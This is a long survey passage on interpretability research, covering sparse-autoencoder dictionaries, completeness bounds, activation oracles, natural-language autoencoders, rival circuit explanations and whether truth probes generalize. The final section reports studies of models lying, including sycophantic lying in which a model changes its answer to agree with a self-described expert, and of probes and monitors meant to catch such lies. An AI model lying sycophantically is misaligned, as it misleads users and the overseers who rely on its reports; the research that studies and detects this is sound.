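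Suppose the most common concept is curved and all the others are ordinary, with frequencies that fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. Once the curve has $n$ features, adding another reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $n^{-(1+\beta)}$. Using that feature for the $i$th concept instead would reduce the loss by an amount proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The best dictionary balances the two, which gives

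$$i \propto n^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the exponent is below 1 and the curve takes up a growing share of the dictionary. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary ten times as large eventually covers only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features all went to a single curve.

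We don't know whether this happens in real networks, because we don't know the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In experiments where the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the loss stopped falling early and extra features were of little use. If real curved concepts vary in strength like this, they may not take up much of a dictionary.

Some of the extra features in the larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet divide concepts that the smallest dictionary already covered, and others cover new concepts. The smallest had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. The number of features in a dictionary is therefore a poor guide to how many concepts it covers.

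### A formal definition of completeness

For some networks, researchers can calculate a limit on how much, in one sense, a set of concepts leaves out. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2020 measure by Yeh and colleagues. That measure reduces each input to its concept scores, converts the scores back into activations, and has the rest of the network classify the result. The more labels the network still gets right, the more complete the set of concepts is.

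Kůr and colleagues compare the results with the network's original outputs instead of with the correct labels. They split a network $f$ into an early part $h$, which turns an input into activations, and a late part $g$, which turns activations into outputs. An encoder $E$ extracts the concept scores and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the activations. They define three errors, all of them root-mean-square averages over some distribution of inputs:

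- The reconstruction error, RE, is the difference between the real activations and the rebuilt ones.
- The fidelity error, FE, is the difference between the network's outputs from the real activations and its outputs from the rebuilt ones.
- The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest error that any function could achieve in predicting the network's outputs from the concept scores.

Their main result is

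$$\mathrm{MCE} \leq \mathrm{FE} \leq L_g \cdot \mathrm{RE}$$

The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and running the rest of the network is one way to predict the outputs, and the best way can't be worse. The second holds because $g$ can magnify a change in its input by at most a factor of $L_g$. For example, if $L_g = 2$, moving the activations by a distance of 1 moves the outputs by at most 2, so the average output error is at most twice the reconstruction error.

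In the small animal-sorting network from earlier, for example, the activations are $A$ (farmyard parts) and $B$ (purring without barking), and the outputs are $2A$, $B$ and ½. The factor of 2 on $A$ makes $L_g = 2$. Suppose a researcher's list contains only $A$, and the decoder always fills in the average value of $B$. $B$ is 1 for four of the sixteen possible inputs and 0 for the other twelve, so its average is 0.25 and the reconstruction error is about 0.43. The bound on the output error is therefore about 0.87. The actual output error is only 0.43, because the missing concept affects the outputs only through $B$, which the network doesn't double. No other function of $A$ could do better, because $A$ carries no information about $B$.

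In real networks, the fidelity error also tends to be smaller than the bound. Kůr and colleagues tested several kinds of autoencoder on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the final layer, and about a tenth slightly earlier in the network. Much of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the outputs. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a bound for parts of a network with many layers, but the result may be too large to be useful.

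As with the notion of completeness that Räz discusses, a list can be complete even if its concepts aren't meaningful. In the animal network, the single number $A + 10B$ takes the values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, and each value determines both $A$ and $B$. A list containing only this number therefore has a completeness error of zero, even though the list mixes two concepts and names neither. Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of the concepts has to be evaluated separately. In the terms used here, their theorem is about complete computation, and only for average inputs, so it can't confirm that a list contains every concept the network has.

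### Concepts without human names

Templeton and colleagues could look for Bexley because it has a name, but nobody can list a network's unnamed concepts to check them against a dictionary. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt presents an argument he made with Robert Geirhos and Been Kim that this problem will grow. Language models form their concepts from trillions of tokens and many kinds of training signal, so as they improve, existing human concepts become less likely to describe what they do. Hewitt proposes inventing new words for the models' concepts.

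Neologism learning adds a new word to a model's vocabulary. Researchers keep the model's existing weights fixed and train only the numbers that represent the word, until asking the model for an answer described by that word produces responses like those in a set of examples. They can then ask the model what the word means.

In one early experiment, the examples for a new word were terse, single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma-3-4B for synonyms of the word, its suggestions included "lack". They tested this with what they call plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word with the suggested description and checks whether the model behaves the same way. "Lack" did make the model's answers terse, though it had looked like a failed synonym. Asked for a "lack answer" on how to make tiramisu, Gemma named three ingredients in one-word sentences and added "Repeat." Explicitly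 asking for a single sentence didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" had a similar but weaker effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Hewitt calls "lack" a machine-only synonym. It does well on the plug-in test because it reproduces the behaviour, but somebody who found "lack" in a list of Gemma's concepts would not guess that it meant terse answers. The test checks whether a description works for the model, while a list for human readers also has to make sense to them. Longer descriptions can be easier for people to understand. For example, Gemma described a word trained on incorrect answers by writing that such answers show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt.

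Neologism learning also starts with examples that a researcher has collected. It can provide a name for a pattern somebody has noticed, but it doesn't search the network for others.

People may be able to learn a network's concept without having a word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They showed positions illustrating these concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves, to four top grandmasters. The grandmasters then did better on further positions of the same kind, though four people is a small sample.

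*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives some evidence about how much of a language model's activity the model can readily put into words. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each token in a model's vocabulary. The direction shows how activations tend to make the model produce that token, now or later. The researchers then approximated activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sums of a few such directions, usually no more than 25. These sums never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

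The verbalizable part also held little of the variance in activations for particular concepts, a median of only 6–7%. The researchers collected these activations by asking Claude to talk about each concept. Yet the verbalizable part had most of the effect on what Claude reported. The researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced part of its activations to change the answer. Replacing the verbalizable part put the new answer among Claude's five most likely outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the activations.

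These figures show that a method based on what a model is ready to say can miss concepts it is using. In one example, a passage was about to continue with an adjective. Claude used the distinction between adjectives and other words both when the researchers asked for the next word and when they asked what part of speech came next. It gave an adjective in the first case, but "adjective" appeared among the lens's top results only in the second. The figures don't mean that over 90% of Claude's concepts have no names. The rest of the activations may include grammar, bookkeeping, or other versions of named concepts, and the lens covers only single-token names.

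### Methods that don't use a list

Some newer methods describe activations in ordinary sentences, without a dictionary. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained copies of language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another copy's activations. They record the activations while the original model reads a text, add them to the oracle's own activations at placeholder positions in a prompt, and ask the oracle a question, such as whether the text is positive. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks that involved predicting the words before or after the recorded activations.

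The oracles could also find information that wasn't in the text. In one test, models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles are often wrong and usually give an answer even when they have little evidence for it.

A list of features can lack an entry for Bexley, but anyone can ask an oracle about Bexley, so coverage has to mean something else for an oracle. One could measure its sensitivity and specificity for a concept, using its answers in place of a feature's activity. Coverage also depends on which questions people ask, because an answer about one concept may leave out others that nobody thought to ask about.

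An oracle can have a gap that its users don't notice. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep secret words such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on each version's activations. The oracles got worse at naming their own model's secret, although the researchers had expected them to specialize in it. For models that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on models with a different secret from the one being read named it in 71%, and those trained on models with the same secret named it in 35%.

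Linear probes could detect the word inside the oracle even when the oracle didn't name it. One plausible explanation is that the word was present throughout the oracle's training, so mentioning it never helped distinguish one example from another. If so, an oracle may miss concepts that are always present in the model it studies.

False answers are also common. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reduced them by asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a secret-word task, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without this filter. But the filter kept answers for only 19.4% of cases, so only about 18% of all cases ended with a correct answer.

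Even a correct answer may not reveal one of the network's concepts. Bauer and colleagues describe text inversion, in which an oracle works out what the original text said and answers from that. If the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge, the oracle could name the bridge without showing that the network groups references to it together.

Natural language autoencoders provide a measure of coverage for free text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version developed at Anthropic, in which one language model turns activations into a few paragraphs of text and another turns the text back into activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The idea is the same as in an SAE, but the description is written in sentences instead of being a list of active features. Researchers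 don't have to choose a question, so the text can mention something they weren't looking for. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a prompt in English, the explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the replies.

The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. But models that had learned only to summarise the preceding text explained 30–40% before the main training began. So a large part of the score may come from describing the input, and text inversion has the same problem.

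The explanations also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme and claims that recurred over several tokens were more often right. Deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. Naming the wrong source can apparently still help the second model get close to the right activations. An explanation can therefore be partly false and still get a high reconstruction score.

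Later work has found that better reconstruction doesn't always bring better explanations. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that training makes the explanations more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen reduced the growth in unsupported details by having the second model estimate the whole range of activations that would fit the text, rather than guess one set. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations reveal things like hidden knowledge or a fabricated answer. Every score improved early in training, but some got worse with further training.

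Even an accurate explanation describes only one set of activations. To build a complete list from millions of explanations, someone would have to decide when two with different wording refer to the same concept. Dictionaries raise a similar problem, because two SAEs trained on the same network can learn different features.

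## Is there one correct list of a network's concepts?

If two dictionaries for the same network contain different features, one of them may be wrong, or they may divide the same activations in different but equally good ways. The idea of a complete list of a network's concepts makes the most sense if there is one right division. Much work on SAEs has proceeded as if there were. In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reconstructed the view behind this work and called it the strong feature hypothesis.

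### The strong feature hypothesis

The hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that a network stores every variable it works with as a direction in activation space, so its whole computation consists of operations on these directions. The second is that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without studying the rest of the network. If both are true, a long enough list of features describes the whole model.

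Either claim could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions that mean nothing to people. For example, one direction might represent how many rounds of an internal procedure have run, like a loop counter in a program. Or a network might have concepts that people easily understand but store them in a more complicated form than directions.

Smith accepts the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions, and there is good evidence for it. The theory of superposition suggested that a method like the SAE should recover meaningful directions, and researchers then used SAEs to find many of them. Changing a feature's value often changes what the model does, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. There is also a theoretical reason to expect directions, since each neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, which makes a direction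 easy to read. The rest of the network may work like the parts researchers have already described, but SAEs can find only directions, so their success can't show that a network contains nothing else.

One of Smith's objections is that nobody has a clear notion of a simple concept. "Dog" might be simple, or it might be a compound of all the breeds. A dictionary could keep dividing concepts until it had one feature for every item in its training data. It would then reconstruct every item without grouping any of them. Smith compares this to a Borges story in which a character gives every number its own name and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

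Smith also argues, following Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use can vary. While studying how small language models handle relative clauses, Smith found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated these features suggested something more specific. A single label based on those texts would have missed what the features did in the relative clauses.

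A third objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a network that plays chess has an internal picture of the board. It still has to use the picture to choose a move. It might look up a stored rule about how knights move, but it would then have to apply that rule, and it can't look up another rule for every application. At some point it must behave correctly without looking up a rule. Its knowledge of how knights move may consist entirely of this behaviour, with no feature for the rule. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit.

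Smith's example is AlphaZero, which chooses moves partly by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one move because a long search gave that move a better expected result, there may be no single place in the program that represents the reason.

Dennett's argument shows that a list of features can't be a complete account, because something has to operate on the features. Every concept could still have a feature, since all the tacit knowledge might lie in the steps between features. Adding a description of those steps to the list would bring the account closer to a complete description of the computation. AlphaZero is a clear case of a decision without an explicit reason, but its search runs in ordinary program code outside the neural network. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search like this in a language model's weights.

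Smith later came to think that the argument had been too cautious and that the hypothesis was wrong. Smith now thinks the regress about applying rules already refuted any version in which each feature has its own meaning. Smith finds it more defensible to say that directions are a network's main internal format, whatever they mean, but doubts that too. On this view, SAEs are still useful approximations for exploring a model.

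### Six features or nine

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how two dictionaries can divide the same activations differently. Suppose a network represents circles, triangles and squares that are each red, green or blue. It has a direction of length 1 for each colour and each shape, all at right angles to one another. It represents each coloured shape as the sum of two directions, such as blue plus square for a blue square.

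A dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, or nine, one for each combination.

| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active on a blue square | "blue" at 1, "square" at 1 | "blue square" at 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sparsity penalty | $2\lambda$ | $1.41\lambda$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape perfectly, but the penalty favours the one with nine features. The arithmetic is the same as for the absorbed feature "short". A dictionary with room for only six features can't include all the combinations, so enlarging it can produce a different list instead of a longer version of the same one. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the two lists would have 200 and 10,000 entries.

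The dictionaries also behave differently on new inputs. If the training data contained no green triangles, the colour and shape features could still reconstruct one, but the features for the other eight combinations could not.

This makes the list of six look better, but it doesn't settle which concepts the network uses. Later layers might use the colour alone, or they might respond separately to each combination of colour and shape, in which case the network would treat blue squares as a kind of their own. The activations are the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to study those later layers to find out.

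### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature in it breaks down into smaller ones. A larger dictionary often has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger dictionary: one for the letters, one for the digits and one for ordinary text encoded in base64. The San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet split into two and then eleven as the dictionaries grew.

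Splitting alone is compatible with a single correct list. The list could be a tree, with the eleven narrower features under San Francisco. To test whether larger dictionaries only add narrower versions of existing features, Leask and colleagues developed stitching, which copies features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If a copied feature improves the reconstruction, it adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already had.

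They applied stitching to eight dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and to two for Gemma 2 2B. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the dictionary with 768. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one.

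So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, as other tests of coverage would suggest. But some features in the larger dictionaries were close to several features in a smaller one, just as "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". A feature like this doesn't fit into a tree because it belongs on two branches.

If large dictionaries contain combinations, it should be possible to break them down into simpler features. Leask and colleagues tried this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on another SAE's feature directions instead of a network's activations. Their meta-SAE described each of the 49,152 directions in one GPT-2 dictionary as a sum of about four features from a set of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The feature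 for the Android operating system broke down into features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

GPT-4o-mini matched the labels of such parts to the right original feature out of five options 73% of the time, where chance would be 20%. The basic features also resembled those that a similarly small SAE learned directly from the network's activations.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts listed for Einstein would fit Max Planck almost as well, apart from the capital E, so whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the other 45%. The meta-SAE also assumes sparsity, like any SAE, so it is one more way of dividing the directions and doesn't show that GPT-2 assembles its concept of Einstein from these parts. Still, the results count against the idea that an SAE becomes canonical once it is large enough, at least for the two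 small models in the study.

### The same training with different random seeds

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. SAE training starts from random numbers generated from a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They paired each feature in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity, once based on the encoder and once based on the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

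Dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had poor labels, but some had good ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest feature in the other dictionary was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that second dictionary might conclude that Pythia had no concept for these abbreviations. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, but larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that features are useful ways to divide activation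 space and should not be treated as a universal list of what the model uses.

A natural reply is that the features shared across dictionaries are the real ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. In their main set-up, about 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. Labels for unstable features often mentioned word fragments, while labels for stable features more often described phrases and broader meanings.

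The proportions depended heavily on the type of SAE. These three had similar numbers of features active at once:

| How the SAE keeps few features active | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty on feature values | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| Keeping the 64 largest values | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |
| A learned threshold for each feature | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

A researcher can therefore get a dictionary with almost no unstable features by choosing the penalty and accepting a worse reconstruction. But stability doesn't show that a list is right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. In the coloured shapes example, the penalty favours the nine combinations whatever the seed, so every run might produce them even if the network uses six concepts.

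A feature can be unstable without being just noise. If part of a network's activations lie on a plane, one dictionary could have features pointing north, south, east and west, and another could have them pointing northeast, southeast, southwest and northwest. The dictionaries share no directions, yet each can describe every point on the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run.

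Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but features for those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In such cases it may be better to list the plane as one item than to pick directions within it. They don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

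### Features in networks that have learned nothing

The case for the strong feature hypothesis relies partly on how meaningful the features look. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights were random numbers. Such models can't predict text, so they have no learned concepts. In many settings, labels for their features still scored about as well as labels for trained models' features. The difference was larger for the smallest models (70 million parameters) than for the largest (6.9 billion).

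This is probably because text is itself sparse. Most words are absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find it. The random models' features mostly responded to one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented something more abstract. Training therefore made a real difference that the labelling scores didn't measure, but a good score doesn't show that training gave the network the concept in the label.

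Comparing SAEs trained with different seeds reveals a difference between trained and random networks. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, few features were stable across seeds, even though the features' labels could still score well.

### Rival explanations of the same computation

The SAE may be a poor tool, and researchers might agree on a single account if they traced the computation itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to search exhaustively to test whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one passes the tests researchers use.

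Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, $A$ and $B$, is 1. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another checks whether only $A$ is 1 and whether only $B$ is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The two methods use different intermediate concepts.

Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network that computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations.

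A made-up pair of neurons shows how one set of activations can support several interpretations. Suppose the first computes $2A + B$ and the second computes $A + 2B$:

| $A$, $B$ | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If the first neuron's threshold is 0.5 and the second's is 2.5, the first means "at least one input is 1" and the second means "both inputs are 1". XOR is then 1 when the first statement is true and the second is false. But if both thresholds are 1.5, the first neuron means "$A$ is 1" and the second means "$B$ is 1", and XOR is 1 when exactly one of these is true. Both interpretations fit all four combinations of inputs.

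A stricter test is to replace a neuron's value with its value on a different input, then check whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. This rules out some interpretations, but not enough to leave only one. Méloux and colleagues used it to look for two XOR algorithms in their network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Widening the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, though many of these probably differ only in trivial ways, such as one unimportant connection. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four operations, so networks that perform more tasks may have fewer competing explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its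 last few layers alone.

Tests of this kind check whether a network follows a given algorithm by using a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which means they look for the variables along directions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task if any reversible map is allowed. The most important assumption is that no layer loses information about the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input, calculate what the algorithm would do with it and store the result as if the network had computed it.

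They also tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated enough map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights on 100% of test examples, even though those models can't do the task.

The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, and such a map may be an extreme case of overfitting that nobody could learn from limited data. Simple maps also distinguished between networks, since a linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training. But a researcher who insists on linear maps assumes that networks store their variables along directions, which is part of the strong feature hypothesis, so a good match can't be independent evidence for that part. Sutter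 and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view, that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its behaviour for researchers to extract. They call an explanation faithful if the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the real ones, so getting the right outputs isn't enough. To argue that the ideal explanation is unique, they adapt the well-known argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't at least roughly true.

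A network's success on new inputs is a good reason to think it has captured some real structure, but a weaker reason to think that only one description of that structure is correct. The six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries predict the same activations for every coloured shape, so both are equally faithful under the definition.

### Other units

Directions may be the wrong things to list. Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture proposed an early alternative, regions of activation space called polytopes. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and as long as no neuron switches, the network computes a single linear formula plus constants. The switching points therefore divide the space into regions with flat sides, each with its own formula. The animal-sorting network has two hidden units, which give it four regions, one for each combination of on and off.

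The weights determine these regions exactly, so researchers don't have to choose how many there are, as they do with an SAE's features. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so Black and colleagues suggest treating groups of neighbouring regions as features. Someone then has to decide where each group ends. In an image classifier and in GPT-2, most of the groups they found had a single recognisable meaning. So did most of the directions they found with an older method, so the experiments didn't strongly favour regions over directions.

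Other researchers propose that networks represent some concepts as curved surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop, and that moving its activations gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changes its answers smoothly. An SAE can capture such a loop with a few directions that span the space containing it, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch of it. In practice, SAEs tend to mix the two. SAEs trained from different seeds may cover the loop in different, equally valid ways, which would explain some of the disagreement between dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues recover such surfaces by looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

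Treating the whole loop as one concept would remove those disagreements but leave others. For example, Llama's representations of colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface on which both hue and lightness vary. The surface could count as one concept, colour, or as two, hue and lightness.

A third approach divides the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes its basic version, in which training splits the weights into components that add up to the original network. Training rewards simple components and the use of only a few of them for each input. In the animal-sorting network, one component could compute "horns or hooves" and another "purrs and doesn't bark". But the first could also be split into two components, one for horns and one for hooves, that add up to the same weights. The reward for using few components favours keeping them together,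 since an animal with both horns and hooves then needs one component instead of two. As with SAEs, what counts as one unit depends partly on what the training rewards.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version of the method to a language model and reports that the resulting components have specific, interpretable roles. In the parts of the model that move information between words, a component typically spans several of the units the designers had divided the work into. The paper also describes editing the model's weights by hand to change its algorithm, a demanding test of whether the components are real. It also raises the question of what kind of description interpretability should try to make as short as possible, which bears on whether there is one correct list of concepts.

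### Several correct lists

A network may have more than one correct list of concepts, just as a road map and a geological map can both be correct while dividing the same island differently. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make the same predictions. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the world's structure makes some divisions into concepts more natural than others, but there could still be more than one natural division.

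The comparison with maps works well for the coloured shapes, because one list translates into the other, with "blue square" becoming "blue" plus "square". It works less well for the XOR algorithms. If one researcher says that the network first checks whether both inputs are 1, and another says that it never does, they disagree about what happens inside the network and can't both be right.

If there are several correct lists, a list can be complete only for a particular choice of units and level of detail, just as a map can show every road without showing every footpath. Researchers would have to state that choice before claiming completeness. They also couldn't conclude that a network lacks a concept just because one dictionary has no feature for it, since training the dictionary with another seed might produce one. Two lists that work equally well on every input so far can still perform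 differently on a new one, as the lists of six and nine would on the first green triangle.

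## Do interpretations hold on inputs that were never tested?

Researchers test an interpretation on a sample of inputs and then rely on it for all the others. For instance, a probe for lying is useful only if it also detects lies unlike those in its training data. An input is called out-of-distribution if it is unlike those used to train a model or test an interpretation.

An interpretation can fail on untested inputs for two reasons. The network may process them differently, as when small language models stopped adding correctly on numbers longer than those in training. Or the network may process them the same way, but the researcher's description may have fit the tested inputs only because of something those inputs had in common.

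### Telling the two failures apart

Suppose a network represents each statement by two numbers. Its later layers use only the first, and they treat the statement as true if that number is positive. On old topics the two numbers always agree, and a researcher happens to fit a probe that reads the second. On a new topic the second number is always zero, so the probe can only guess. At least three networks would give this result:

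| Network | True, old topic | False, old topic | True, new topic | False, new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Blank | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Reversed | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The steady network still distinguishes true statements from false ones, and only the probe has failed. The blank network no longer distinguishes them, and the reversed network treats true statements as false and false ones as true.

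A new probe trained on the new topic fails for the blank network, where there is nothing left to read, but works for the other two. Training one probe on both topics doesn't distinguish the steady network from the reversed one, because a single formula works on both topics in each network. In the steady network that formula is the first number, and in the reversed network it is three times the second number minus the first. To tell these networks apart, the researcher has to change each number and watch the output to find which one the later layers use, then compare that number's sign on the two topics.

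### Probes for truth

Most studies of whether probes generalize test an existing probe on new data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes instead. They altered true and false statements by adding typos, changing the word order to sound like Yoda, or machine-translating them into French and Spanish. They then trained and tested more than 2,000 probes on the altered statements, across ten language models.

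On the simplest set of statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.96 or higher, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, and they fell about as fast for questions that the model could answer correctly in their original form. Because the probes had been retrained on the altered wording, the network itself seems to have separated truth from falsehood less clearly. An earlier study had also found that probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, but Haller and colleagues' retrained probes did just as well on negated statements, so that failure came from the old probes rather than the network.

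The fall in probe scores doesn't prove that the network lost the information about which statements were true. The probes read activations only at the last token of each statement, and the information may have survived elsewhere. The largest Llama model had the steepest fall in probe scores, but larger models were slightly more robust when the researchers asked them directly whether a statement was true.

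*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes in Llama 3.3 70B on new kinds of input without retraining them. It covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the other four, but such probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other kind, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie.

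A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that the narrower probes had missed them. If so, the network represents truth the same way across the data sets. But a joint probe can also succeed by combining directions that the network uses separately, as in the reversed network. Ying and colleagues' steering experiment on a smaller Llama model gives this second explanation some support. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while the general direction reduced it.

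*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on a mixture of tasks did much worse on a task left out of the mixture. This is compatible with the result for joint training, because Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie they tested it on. A monitor that has to catch a new kind of lie is more like the probes tested on a left-out task, since its training data contains no examples of that kind.

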